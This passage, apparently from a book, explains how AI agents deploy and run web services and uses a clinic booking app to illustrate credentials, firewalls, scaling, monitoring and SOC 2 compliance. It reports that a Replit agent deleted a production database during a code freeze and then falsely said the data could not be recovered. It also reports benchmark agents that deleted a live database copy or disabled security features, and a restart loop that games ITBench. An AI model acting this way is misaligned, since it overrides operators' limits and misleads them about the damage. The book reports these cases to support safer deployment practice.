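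He then deployed the site on Vercel, a hosting company that builds websites automatically from code on GitHub. The first build failed because of small errors that hadn't stopped the site from running on his own computer. After he fixed them, the site still didn't work, and it took him an hour to find out why. His API keys were in a file that he had correctly kept out of the code on GitHub, so Vercel never received them. He had to enter them on Vercel's settings page as environment variables, which are values that a server passes to a program when the program starts. He also found that Vercel had put his unfinished private project at a public address that was easy to guess.

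For logins he used Clerk, which required him to own a domain before it would serve real users. He bought menugen.app, connected it to Vercel and changed its DNS records, the entries that tell browsers where to find a site. To let people log in with Google, he created a project and a credential on Google's site and waited for approval. Then he went back and forth between the settings of Vercel, Clerk and Google until they worked together. He thought about giving up at this point.

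Taking payments required another account, with Stripe, and more keys. Claude made a serious design mistake. It matched payments to users by email address, so a customer who logged in with one address and paid with another might never have received what they bought. Karpathy noticed the problem and Claude fixed it. To switch from test payments to real ones, he had to set up the product and its price again and copy the new keys to both his computer and Vercel.

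The app also needed a database and a queue for slow jobs. He postponed both to avoid setting up more accounts and keys, so users lost their pictures when they refreshed the page.

Karpathy spent most of his time in browser tabs, changing settings that the model could not access. He suggested that services offer command-line tools and documentation that people can give directly to a model. He also wanted a platform with the domain, hosting, login, payments and database already connected.

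### Agents that open accounts

About a year later, companies began to sell what he had asked for. On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare, which hosts websites and manages DNS records, announced that agents could open an account, start a paid subscription, buy a domain and deploy an application (PPC Land, 2026). Cloudflare designed the underlying protocol with Stripe. According to Cloudflare, a person can still be asked for permission but no longer has to copy tokens or type in card details.

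Stripe Projects lets an agent sign up for and pay for other companies' services from the command line. When Stripe (2026) opened it to everyone that spring, it covered 32 providers, including Vercel, Clerk and Supabase. Stripe's president, John Collison, said the leading edge was now "vibe deploying".

An agent working alone could still get stuck if nobody had signed in beforehand. *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes how login pages and confirmation codes built for humans stopped such agents. Since June, an agent can deploy to Cloudflare without an account, but the site disappears after 60 minutes unless a person claims it.

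In the same month, Banna wrote in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* that agents can write code and connect it to services like Stripe's independently, but that setting up infrastructure and accounts, managing credentials and connecting services were "still too hard for agents to do on their own". Stripe sells a product meant to solve this problem, and the post announces 16 more providers for it, but the claim is credible because it matches the experience of Karpathy, who was not selling such a product. Weinmeister (2026), writing for Google, another vendor, describes a similar experience in *Ship code within minutes with the Gemini CLI DevOps Extension*. He could build a web app very quickly but would then spend the rest of the afternoon on permissions and configuration files, so he often left the app on his laptop instead of deploying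 it.

Most of these obstacles came from websites designed for people, so they are accidental difficulties in Brooks's sense and will probably keep shrinking. A command line can't shorten the wait for another company's approval, though, and it leaves the customer with more to keep track of. In an account that Stripe Projects (2026) published in May, a user found that the agent set up services faster than the user could understand the whole system. The hard part became working out who owned what, how the pieces fitted together and what they cost to run.

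Levelbrook's *The Agent Can Deploy. Credentials Were the Hard Part* (2026) describes where this can lead. Its author, an engineer whose agent has put some forty projects online, found about eighteen deployments that served no current purpose. Deleting them was risky because someone might still have been using one. The engineer now keeps a file with a row for each deployment, which the agent updates whenever it changes the hosting. If an agent opened the clinic's accounts under a receptionist's email address, such a file would at least show what the clinic might lose when the receptionist left.

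### Limiting what an agent can do

A program that holds a credential can do everything the credential permits, whether or not anyone asked it to. An agent may misunderstand its task, or follow an instruction an attacker has hidden in a web page it reads. The safest approach is to give the agent only the permissions its task needs, a principle called least privilege.

Levelbrook's agent uses two tokens for this reason, one that can upload a new version of an existing site and one that can edit DNS records. A mistake with the upload token can at worst publish a bad version, which the engineer fixes by deploying again. A mistake with the DNS token could stop the company's email or send visitors to somebody else's server. With separate tokens, an agent that goes wrong during an upload can't damage the domain.

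Narrow permissions can cause confusing errors. If Cloudflare's deployment tool isn't given an account ID, it tries to list the accounts that its API token can access. A properly restricted token doesn't have permission to list them, so the tool reports a permissions error, even though it only needs the account ID. Someone who took the message literally would give the token more permissions than it should have.

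Levelbrook's sites mostly consist of fixed files, which makes a bad version easy to undo. The clinic's program can read and change appointments, so anyone who can deploy it can also deploy code that deletes them all. A deployment token for the clinic is therefore almost as powerful as the database password, even though it can't open the database directly. The clinic could divide up the credentials like this:

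| Credential | Worst result of a mistake | Who or what holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Test database password | Invented patients disappear | The agent |
| Token for the test site | The test site breaks | The agent, with a token that expires after an hour |
| Token for the live site | Appointments leak or disappear | The release system, after tests and a person's approval |
| DNS token | Email stops, or patients reach an impostor's site | The manager, who enables it for a single change |
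| Live payment key | Wrong charges and refunds | The live server only |

Short-lived tokens limit the damage if they leak, for example through a log file. Approval works best for a few risky actions, because a manager who has to approve fifty harmless commands a day will soon approve commands without reading them.

Anthropic gives similar advice to companies that run its agents in their release systems. The agents should start with tasks that only read data, work in isolated containers with short-lived tokens, and have no production credentials by default. They should submit any code they write as a pull request. Agents that need to deploy should get a separate short list of permitted operations for each environment, such as deploying or rolling back. Stripe Projects creates separate credentials for development and production, uses the development ones by default, and lets customers cap spending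 at each provider.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building applications with AI, deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-business community SaaStr. He had declared a code freeze, so nothing was supposed to change. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it manually. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the application was a demo, but the deleted data was real, and Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work.

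At the time, Replit used the same database for previews, tests and the live application. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to The Stack, he said Replit had begun automatically separating the development and production databases "to prevent this categorically". He also announced better tools for restoring data and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

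Siddiqi argues that people wrongly treated this as an AI problem. The agent could delete the data only because two environments shared one credential, and any later agent could have made the same mistake. Siddiqi is right that the remedy is to separate the credentials. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, and it did so anyway, whereas an agent without the production password can't use it. But separate credentials wouldn't have prevented the agent from falsely stating that the data were gone, which could have led a less persistent customer to give up.

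A published application on Replit now gets its own production database. According to the documentation, some things don't carry over from development, including functions, triggers and grants (the permissions a database gives its users). The clinic would have to repeat its access tests on the live system, because it might not apply the same access rules as the development version.

Some releases also have to change the live database, for instance to add a column for waived fees. The agent can write that change and try it on a test database, and the release system can run it on the live one after making a backup and getting approval. The test database should contain invented patients. If somebody copies real patient records into it to make testing more realistic, the agent will again have access to their health data.

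### Names, certificates and private connections

DNS translates a name such as book.example.com into the numeric address of a server. Other computers store that address for up to the time set in the DNS record. If that time is a day and the clinic moves to a new server, some patients will keep reaching the old one until the next day and may make bookings that nobody sees. The builder can avoid this by setting a shorter storage time in the record before the move.

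The server also needs a certificate, which lets a browser confirm that it has reached the right site and encrypt the connection. A certificate authority issues one after checking that the applicant controls the name, often by requesting a particular file from the site. Levelbrook describes a default setting in Cloudflare's DNS records that breaks this check. The setting sends visitors through Cloudflare's own servers, so the authority's request never reaches the clinic's server. The resulting error looks like a fault in the server's software. The engineer doesn't expect the agent to find the cause itself and tells it to turn the setting off for new records, though a strong model today might well find the cause. Certificates expire, often after 90 days, so renewal has to be automatic.

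A firewall controls which computers may connect to which parts of the system. Patients' browsers need to reach only the web server. The web server needs to reach the database, the payment company and the patient-record system. The record system may run on a computer in the clinic's back office, and opening the office network to the internet would expose that computer. A VPN, an encrypted private connection between the office network and the web server's network, avoids this. If the record system belongs to an outside company, the company may accept connections only from an address it has approved. Many hosting services send requests from changing addresses, so the clinic may have to pay for a fixed one and ask the company to approve it.

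### One rule that opens the database

Suppose the program has just moved to Amazon's cloud and can't connect to its PostgreSQL database. The agent finds that the firewall is blocking the connection and adds a rule. It writes the rule for Terraform, a tool that creates servers and networks from text files:

```
resource "aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule" "database" {
  security_group_id = aws_security_group.database.id
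  ip_protocol       = "tcp"
  from_port         = 5432
  to_port           = 5432
  cidr_ipv4         = "0.0.0.0/0"
}
```

PostgreSQL normally uses port 5432. In the last line, the number after the slash is how many of an address's 32 bits have to match. Since it is zero, all of the roughly 4.3 billion addresses match. The web server can now connect, so the error disappears and patients can book. If the database has a public address, anyone else on the internet can connect to it too. They would still need a password, but one leaked password would let them in.

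The correct rule replaces the last line with a reference to the web server's group:

```
  referenced_security_group_id = aws_security_group.web_server.id
```

Now only machines in that group can connect, even if their addresses change. The old rule has to be deleted, because Amazon allows a connection if any rule permits it. The database should also have no public address, so that a single bad rule can't expose it to the internet.

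The booking page works with either rule, so the builder has to try to connect to the database from outside, for instance from a laptop at home, and check that the attempt fails. An automatic scanner can also find the text "0.0.0.0/0" next to a database port before anyone applies the file. Private connections don't help applications whose pages query the database directly from the browser.

### Security settings for servers

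Engineers call files like this infrastructure as code. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), a study of pull requests on GitHub, found that 34.0% of agents' infrastructure changes created something new, a larger share than for people's changes. The defaults agents choose therefore matter.

In *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code* (August 2026), Konala, Kumar and colleagues examined such defaults in code for Ansible, a tool that installs and configures software on servers using packages of instructions called roles. They compared 278 roles for two programs, the web server Tomcat and the database MongoDB. Sixteen AI models wrote 32 of the roles, and people wrote and publicly shared the other 246.

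The researchers first asked each model for a Tomcat role without mentioning security. Only one of the 16 scored above the average for security among all the Tomcat roles. None used Ansible's encrypted storage for passwords, and six did not set file permissions. Then the researchers gave the models good practices for Ansible, along with security rules from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit that publishes checklists for configuring common software. One rule is to turn off a port through which somebody could shut Tomcat down. Only four models produced usable code under these instructions. The researchers installed the results and checked them with the CIS's scanner.

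| Author of the role | Tomcat rules met (of 21) | MongoDB rules met (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 95.2% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Pixtral Large | 47.1% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.1% | 85.7% |
| Best human-written role | 23.8% | 42.9% |

The comparison with people is unfair, because the models had the checklist in front of them and the people probably weren't writing for it. Konala and colleagues conclude that the other 12 models could write code but couldn't follow so many constraints at once. But each model had only one attempt at each role, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed because of incomplete code and syntax errors. A coding agent would have run the role, seen the errors and tried again. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, but the finding that the checklist helped probably still holds for newer ones. Security requirements helped in Farinha's experiment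 too.

### Configurations that survive a restart

A server can work when the agent finishes and stop working later. In *InfraBench*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested for this with 12 jobs on containers, virtual machines and physical servers, including setting up a storage cluster and repairing a faulty network configuration. Eighteen combinations of agent program and model attempted each job three times, usually with a 30-minute limit.

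The systems passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the service worked, but only 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, for example through a restart. Some agents changed a running machine's network settings without saving them. The clinic's firewall rule would also disappear on a restart if it existed only in the running server's memory.

The agents passed only 38.9% of the checks on cleaning up afterwards. Those checks came from just two jobs, so the result is weak evidence about cleanup in general. In one job, 53 of 54 checks failed because a marker for an open incident was still there after the repair. The agents couldn't see the grading criteria, so they may not have known that the marker mattered.

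The best combination, Anthropic's Fable 5 in Claude Code, did everything right in 28 of 36 attempts. An operator who can't tell which eight went wrong has to check all 36. A review of the agents' commands also found a few dangerous shortcuts. One agent deleted a live copy of a database to repair a cluster. Another switched off a security feature on seven machines because one of the feature's profiles was blocking its work.

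### Agents that configure networks

Large networks are harder to configure, because a change to one router can affect traffic far away. In *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), agents configured small emulated networks from a description of the goal. They had up to 20 turns to change settings, run diagnostic commands and try again. Hidden tests then checked the network's behaviour.

DeepSeek V4 Pro did best, passing every test on 85.2% of the 480 tasks. Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, did so on 4.6%. Some agents failed because they replaced the addresses in the task with their own, which produced a consistent network but not the one specified. The stronger models used more than half of their actions for checking. In one run, an agent added a routing rule that silently replaced an earlier one, noticed that traffic was taking the wrong path and restored the earlier rule. Liu and colleagues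 tested only models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek V4 families, so other models might score higher. However, their tests could miss side effects, and real networks are much larger.

Models can already help predict the effects of a change in large networks. *RoutingBench* (Ding, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could trace the path of traffic before and after a change. GPT-5.4, given instructions for finding the relevant settings, was right 99.5% of the time in a simulated network of 50,000 routers. A standard analysis tool ran out of memory at 8,000 routers. When there were several changes at once, or two connected data centres, the model's accuracy fell from over 90% with dozens of routers to just over 70% with thousands.

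The newest test, from September, varied the tools instead of the model. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) had an agent make the same change on a live test network through two interfaces. The first was an ordinary command line, where the agent could type anything. In the second, the agent stated which connection it wanted, and a program made the change, checked it and undid it if something failed. The agent failed all six runs with the command line and succeeded in all six with the second interface, at about a tenth of the cost. If the two interfaces were equally good, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about once in 32 times (2 × ½⁶). The trial was very small, though, and the researchers had built the second interface themselves.

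The agent didn't damage any other service on the network in either case, even when it failed. Bracciale and colleagues attribute this to the network, which kept its customers' connections isolated. A clinic can get similar protection by putting its database on a private network that the agent has no permission to change. The clinic can also choose a hosting service where the agent requests "a private database for this web server" and the service writes the firewall rules, so nobody has to type 0.0.0.0/0 or remember to delete it.

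## Keeping the service fast and available

Patients may find the clinic's booking page slow or unreachable at the busiest hour, even with the program on a live server and the database on a private network. Latency is the time a user waits for a response, and load is the number of requests that arrive in a given time. A system scales if its latency stays acceptable as its load and data grow. It is reliable if it keeps working when one of its parts fails.

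### 201 queries for one page

Every morning the receptionists open a page that lists the day's 200 appointments with the patients' names. An agent might write it like this:

```
appointments = database.run("SELECT * FROM appointments WHERE day = %s", [today])
for each appointment in appointments:
    patient = database.run("SELECT name FROM patients WHERE id = %s",
                           [appointment.patient_id])
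    show appointment.time, patient.name
```

The program runs one query for the list and another for each of the 200 appointments, which makes 201. If each takes 5 milliseconds, mostly for the trip to the database server and back, the page needs about a second. One joined query fetches the same information in a single trip:

```sql
SELECT a.time, p.name
FROM appointments a
JOIN patients p ON p.id = a.patient_id
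WHERE a.day = %s
```

Programmers call the slow version the N+1 query problem. It gets worse in proportion to the data:

| Appointments on the page | Queries in the slow version | Time at 5 ms per query |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 0.06 seconds |
| 200 | 201 | 1 second |
| 2,000 (two weeks) | 2,001 | 10 seconds |

A developer who tests the page with ten invented appointments waits 0.06 seconds, which is too short to notice. If the database runs on the developer's laptop, a query may take only 0.2 milliseconds, and even 200 appointments will load without a noticeable delay. Both versions show the right names, so the ordinary tests pass. A reviewer can miss the fault too, because many programs use a library that fetches a patient's row whenever the code reads `appointment.patient.name`, so the code contains no visible SELECT statement.

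The builder can find such faults by filling the test database with a realistic number of invented patients and adding a test that fails if the page runs more than, say, three queries. Counting queries works better than timing the page, because times vary between computers. An agent can write this test in minutes, but somebody has to tell it how many appointments the clinic has.

Some pages slow down months after launch, without any change to the code, because the database has more rows to read. At 200 appointments a day, the appointments table grows by about 50,000 rows a year. Unless the table has an index, which works like the index of a book, the database reads every row to find today's appointments.

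### When everybody books at once

Suppose the page that shows patients the free slots also takes a second, and the program has five connections to the database. Each request uses one connection for that second, so the program can serve five requests a second. One morning the clinic texts all its patients that they can book flu vaccinations, and eight requests a second arrive. The backlog grows by three a second. After a minute 180 people are waiting, and the last will wait 36 seconds. If the page took 10 milliseconds, the same five connections could serve 500 requests a second.

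Retries from phones make the overload worse. When a phone gives up after ten seconds and tries again, the server may still be working on the first request, whose answer nobody will read. These retries can keep the server overloaded after the rush ends. If the normal load is three requests a second and each phone tries three times, the server receives nine a second, which is still more than the five it can handle.

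Engineers call this a metastable failure. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) reproduced one in a hotel-booking program. They set the program to give up on a connection after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times. They then sent it 3,000 requests a second and briefly overloaded a processor. The requests all timed out and retried together, and the program didn't recover even after the processor did. The usual remedies are to make phones wait longer before each retry, with some randomness so that they don't all retry at once, and to have the server refuse excess requests immediately.

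A cache reduces the load by storing an answer and reusing it. If the program recalculates the free slots only every 30 seconds, a patient may occasionally pick one that somebody has just taken. The database rule against double booking will reject the booking, so this is only a minor inconvenience. Caching Anna's list of appointments is more dangerous. If the cache identifies pages by web address alone, it may send Ben the copy it stored for Anna. The ownership check won't prevent this, because it runs only when the program builds the page.

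Some work can wait, so the program can put confirmation emails in a queue and send them after the patient has seen the booking on the screen. But a queue can hide a failure, because the page keeps working while unsent emails pile up.

### Noticing a fault and undoing it

Monitoring means recording how a running system behaves and alerting someone when something goes wrong. Averages are a poor guide to speed. If 95 of 100 pages load in 0.05 seconds and five take ten seconds, the average is about 0.55 seconds, which no patient experienced. Engineers therefore watch figures such as the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of requests finish.

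Even large companies miss faults that don't look like crashes. In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, Tyson Singer, Spotify's head of technology and platforms, describes how podcast episodes that normally appeared within minutes took hours on 24 June 2026. A scheduled batch job was competing with new episodes for computers, a recent quality improvement had increased the computing each episode needed, and a scheduling bug had cut throughput by about 10%. Spotify also had two older weaknesses. A file could fail to process without alerting anyone, and valid video episodes could wait unnoticed in a full queue.

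Spotify fixed the scheduler, added capacity, gave batch jobs a lower priority and began monitoring the whole path from upload to publication. The clinic could monitor its whole booking process with a small program that, every ten minutes, books an appointment for a fake patient, checks that the confirmation email arrives, and cancels the booking. This would catch a stuck queue, an expired certificate or a full disk, even if nobody had anticipated those faults.

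When a new release causes a fault, the quickest remedy is usually to roll back to the previous version. A rollback restores the program but not the data, so if the new version sent 300 patients the wrong time, they will still have it. The old version may also fail if the release deleted a database column that it needs. Careful teams therefore add a replacement column in one release and delete the old one several releases later.

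Someone also has to decide what the clinic does while the service is down. It could print the next day's list every evening and put a phone number on the error page. An agent can set up both, but a manager has to choose who answers an alert at six in the morning.

### More changes, more failures

AI-assisted development has more than doubled the number of code changes Spotify merges each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Even if each change is as safe as before, twice as many changes cause twice as many failures. If the share that fails also rises, failures more than double. InfoQ (2026) describes a sample calculation by Google's DORA programme that assumes the failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. A team that went from 100 changes a month to 200 would then go from five failures a month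 to 12.

The 6% is an assumption, but DORA has survey evidence that the rate is rising. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on answers from nearly 5,000 technology professionals, collected between 13 June and 21 July 2025. It measures two aspects of delivery:

- Throughput combines how long a change takes to reach users, how often a team deploys, and how quickly it recovers from a failed deployment.
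- Instability combines the share of deployments that need immediate repair and the share that teams make only because something broke in production.

In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. In 2025, it found that higher adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with higher instability. DORA also tested the argument that fast teams can tolerate more failures because they fix them sooner. It found no sign that AI adoption reduced instability's harm to products or weakened its link with burnout.

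DORA asked people about their own teams and did not measure deployments directly. It surveyed them at one point in time and compared people who use AI more with similar people who use it less, so the researchers avoid calling the differences effects of AI. Their measure of adoption also includes how much a person trusts AI's output, so people who have had good experiences with AI score higher. This probably makes AI look better on most outcomes, which makes the bad result for instability more convincing. Respondents mostly used chat and autocomplete, and agents have changed a great deal since the survey.

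Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, is not surprised that throughput improves first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster (TechTarget). Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability that comes with more changes to weak controls, such as too little automated testing and slow feedback. If so, instability should fall as teams improve their controls, but it rose with AI adoption in both 2024 and 2025.

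Faros, which sells software that measures engineering teams, reports more alarming figures in *How to use DORA's AI ROI calculator*. Its data on 22,000 developers show that under high AI adoption, incidents per pull request rose by 243% and monthly incidents by 58%. If both figures describe the same teams, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half (1.58 / 3.43 = 0.46), but Demirer and colleagues found that it rose. Faros may have averaged the two figures over different groups. The 58% figure seems safer to rely on, but other changes at those companies may also have contributed to the increase.

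### Whether AI caused the outage

Clark and colleagues cite a Business Insider report from March 2026 that Amazon tightened its controls on code after several outages, including one caused by AI. The report is evidence that an AI-assisted change can bring down a major service, but changes written by people can too. To judge whether AI-written changes fail more often, we would need to know how many changes of each kind were made, as well as how many outages each kind caused.

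Singer says "AI slop" is not among the causes of Spotify's recent troubles, and calls the causes of the June delays "garden variety". Spotify is a prominent user of coding agents, so Singer has some reason to favor this conclusion, but teams had faults like the scheduling bug and the missing alerts long before AI.

In another failure this year, an automated library upgrade passed Spotify's checks but failed in production and affected users. Singer does not say whether an agent wrote the upgrade. Spotify has automated such upgrades for years and, according to *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*, has merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance changes, most of them without human involvement. The company responded to the failure by strengthening its safeguards, expanding its capacity to roll back, and scheduling automated changes for the working hours of the team that owns the software,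 so that people who understand it are available if a change fails.

AI contributed indirectly to a third problem. When one of Spotify's regions fails, the company moves its traffic to another. Demand for AI has used up much of the industry's spare computing capacity, so some moves that users once wouldn't have noticed caused visible problems. After an incident in May, Spotify doubled the capacity it reserves at the edge of its network.

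Spotify's slowest kind of failure affects its mobile app. Each release can look healthy while small losses of quality build up over many releases or affect only certain phones. Singer says Spotify has gone through this cycle for over a decade, and that the faster pace of change has shortened it. A check that compares each release only with the previous one will miss the decline. The clinic's free-slots page could become 2% slower every week without triggering an alert, and after a year it would take 2.8 times as long to load.

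### Waiting for the tests

Automated tests can make more changes safe, but they take time and computing power. Spotify's teams could once tolerate gaps in their tests because a person reviewed every change. When changes began to merge without human review, the company had to strengthen its tests considerably, according to ZenML, which sells tools for running AI systems.

In *AI has moved the bottlenecks in software development* (2026), Jeremy Miller, who owns a software tooling company and maintains the open-source projects Wolverine and Marten, says he now considers continuous integration runs the main bottleneck in his work. AI made it easy to write many more tests, so Wolverine now has 46 continuous integration checks and Marten has 32. Some run the same tests on different versions of the database and the programming platform. The checks run on GitHub's computers, and GitHub limits how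 many can run at once.

If each of 46 checks takes five minutes, a change needs 230 minutes of computer time. Twenty computers provide 1,200 minutes an hour, enough for about five changes. If agents produced ten changes an hour, the queue of changes waiting to be checked would keep growing.

Miller is running more tests on his own machine when the risk is low, and thinks projects should choose which checks each change needs. This is hard because a small edit to a shared function can break a distant feature whose tests didn't run. Buying more computers also helps companies that can afford it. Confident Commit reports that, in CircleCI's August data, teams run more checks per workflow and the workflows still finish sooner, which suggests that the extra computing helps. The limit on testing is therefore partly money, and is probably easier to remove than a shortage of people who can judge a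 change. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) lists both among the early costs of adopting AI.

### Agents that diagnose faults

If agents cause more failures, they might also repair them. Clark and colleagues tested this with SREGym, a benchmark of 90 problems in site reliability engineering, the job of keeping services running. In each problem, the agent gets access to a running application made of many small services, with a deliberately introduced fault such as a wrong network port, a buggy release or a failing disk. The agent can read logs and measurements and run commands. It first submits an explanation of the cause, then repairs the system.

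An AI judge compares the explanation with the real cause, using nine yes-or-no questions. On a sample of 100 explanations, it agreed with a human expert 95% of the time. A program checks the repair by testing whether the fault is gone and the application is healthy. Each system tried every problem three times, with and without brief, harmless disturbances unrelated to the fault ("noise"). The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

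| Agent and model | Found the cause | Repaired the system | Both | Both, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

Both coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, kept up with Stratus, an agent built for operations. Codex took about six minutes on average to finish a repair and Claude Code about 12, counting timed-out attempts as 30 minutes.

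The agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause. With noise, that anomaly was sometimes a harmless disturbance, and in several cases an agent found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it as unrelated. Without noise, Claude Code still repaired 54% of the failures it had explained wrongly. Agents sometimes matched a symptom to a familiar remedy and sometimes kept trying fixes until one worked. Both coding agents often restarted services. A lucky repair helps patients as much as any other, but a fault nobody understands may come back.

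The scores were much lower on 13 problems of types that earlier benchmarks lacked, including hardware faults and failures with several interacting causes. Without noise, Claude Code found the cause and repaired the system in 28% of its attempts at these problems, and Codex did so in 15%. When a disk returned intermittent errors, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application every time and never proposed examining the disk. On the metastable failures, no agent identified both the aggressive retries and the shortage of resources that together caused the collapse. The sample is small, though, and Claude Code's score rose to 49% when noise was added, which is very unlikely to have helped.

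SREGym's problems are harder to cheat on than those in ITBench, an earlier benchmark of the same kind. According to Clark and colleagues, a program that keeps restarting services can "solve" eight of ITBench's 18 repair problems, because restarts clear the alert without removing the fault. They are comparing a competitor with their own work, but others can easily check the claim by running a restart loop. One limit of SREGym is that its applications are copies without real customers, so a reckless repair harms no one. The models tested also date from the first months of 2026, and the best current ones would probably do better.

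### How much of the work platforms and agents can absorb

Managed hosting already does much of the work of keeping a service fast and available. Hosting companies such as Vercel start more copies of a program when traffic rises and restart the ones that crash, and database companies make backups and install updates. Amazon, Microsoft and others now sell agents that investigate alerts. A good platform can also greatly reduce routine work. Spotify's production code had been growing seven times as fast as its number of engineers, and upgrades and migrations were taking up more and more of their time. The company has automated 2.5 million changes.

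A clinic that uses such services can avoid most of the work of running servers. But running more copies of its program would not fix the page with 201 queries, because every copy queries the same database. The clinic would pay for the extra copies, and they could make the page slower. An operations agent that reads the database's log would have a good chance of finding this fault, because it lies in the application, where the agents in SREGym did best. The agent could then propose the joined query as an ordinary pull request. The clinic might also let the agent restart the program or roll back a release without approval, since it can reverse either action if the agent has misjudged the cause.

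Neither a platform nor an agent can decide how much reliability the clinic should pay for. A second database in another city would add to the monthly bill to protect against a failure that may never happen. Spotify now accepts that its less important services may have no computers to run on when a region fails, so it has had to rank its services. The clinic would have to rank its features too, and would probably put the doctors' list for today above new bookings for next month.

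## Meeting legal and audit requirements

The clinic can choose how much reliability to pay for, but it must comply with privacy law from the first real booking. Contracts add more rules. Card companies set conditions for taking payments, and a hospital may ask the seller for an auditor's report before buying booking software. For each rule, somebody has to work out what the software and the staff must do, and be able to prove later that they did it.

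### From a rule to evidence

SOC 2 is an audit that business customers, especially American ones, often expect of software companies. An independent accountant examines the company against the published Trust Services Criteria. These set aims, such as disabling credentials that are no longer valid, and leave the methods to the company and its auditor. A company selling the booking system to hundreds of clinics would probably need a SOC 2 report, but a single clinic is unlikely to need one.

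To meet an aim, the company chooses a control, a specific safeguard that an auditor can check.

| Aim | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People who leave lose their access | The manager takes them off the staff list the same day, and the server checks the list on every request | The list's change history, next to the leaving dates in the payroll |
| Nobody can read a stolen disk | The database encrypts its storage | A dated export of the database's settings |
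| The company can recover lost data | Backups run every night, and somebody restores one every three months | A record of each restoration and who checked the result |
| Somebody notices staff reading records out of curiosity | The program logs every opened record, and the manager reviews a sample each month | The log and the manager's notes |

Code can do nearly all the work in the second row, but the other three controls also depend on a person doing something regularly.

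For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, the auditor tests whether the company's controls worked over several months. If six receptionists left in that time, the auditor may compare their leaving dates with the dates the change history gives for closing their accounts. An account that stayed open nine days too long counts against the company even if somebody has closed it since. An agent can write a missing control in a minute, but nobody can honestly produce a log for last March if none was kept. A company that starts today has to wait months for this kind of report, however fast its agents work.

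Some compliance duties don't involve code. In *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), researchers at Vanta, a company that sells compliance software, tested AI-written code against SOC 2. They had to leave out every criterion that a single file of code can't meet, including risk assessment, physical access, incident response, supplier management and recovery tests. They also left out the privacy criteria, which cover notice, consent and people's rights over their data.

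The clinic has most of these duties in some form. Its program can display a privacy notice and record the patient's consent, but the notice has to be true. If an agent adds a service that counts visitors to the booking page, that service may receive data the notice doesn't mention. After a leak, somebody has to decide which patients to tell. The clinic also needs contracts with the companies that handle patients' data for it, such as its hosting and email providers. If an agent reads live records to find a bug, the company running the AI model also receives health data, so the clinic needs a contract with it too.

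Sometimes the easiest control is to avoid holding the data. If patients type their card numbers into the payment company's own form, the numbers never reach the clinic's server, and the clinic has to follow far fewer of the card industry's rules.

### Vanta's SOC 2 experiment

In July 2026, Vanta's researchers tested which controls a model adds unasked and how much one extra sentence in the request changes the result. They gave four tasks to three of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Each model did each task twice, in separate sessions. The first request only described the task. The second also said that the data was sensitive and that the program had to meet SOC 2, but it didn't name any controls. This produced 24 programs.

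The researchers wrote 12 to 15 yes-or-no items for each task before generating any code, and tied each item to one of the criteria. They then read the code without running it. The table shows the share of items each model met without and with the sentence.

| Task | Items | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login service | 14 | 86% → 86% | 79% → 86% | 86% → 89% |
| Database on Amazon's cloud, written in Terraform | 13 | 77% → 100% | 77% → 100% | 88% → 100% |
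| Page for uploading documents with a name and email address | 12 | 50% → 92% | 50% → 100% | 75% → 100% |
| Tool that saves files to S3, Amazon's storage service | 15 | 47% → 87% | 47% → 93% | 50% → 100% |

Scores ranged from 47% to 88% without the sentence and from 86% to 100% with it. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 23 to 50 points, but the gains were smaller on the login service, where the first two models gained 4 points on average and Fable 5 gained nothing. Opus 5 also gained only 12 points on the database, because it had started higher.

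The infrastructure code for a database scored 77% or more unprompted, while the application code for a storage tool scored about 50%. The researchers had expected the opposite. They now think that models add a control without being asked when it is part of how people normally write that kind of code. Terraform's description of a database has a setting for encryption, so a model that fills in the settings will probably include it. A program can save files to S3 without error even if it omits the extra calls that would make the storage safer. The researchers formed this explanation after seeing the results for four tasks, so it still needs testing.

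The scoring method accounts for some of the storage tool's low score. Since 2023, Amazon has encrypted new storage and blocked public access to it by default, so code that leaves out those two calls still gets both protections. Counting both as met raises the first two models from 47% to 60% without the sentence and shrinks the average gain from 43 points to about 30.

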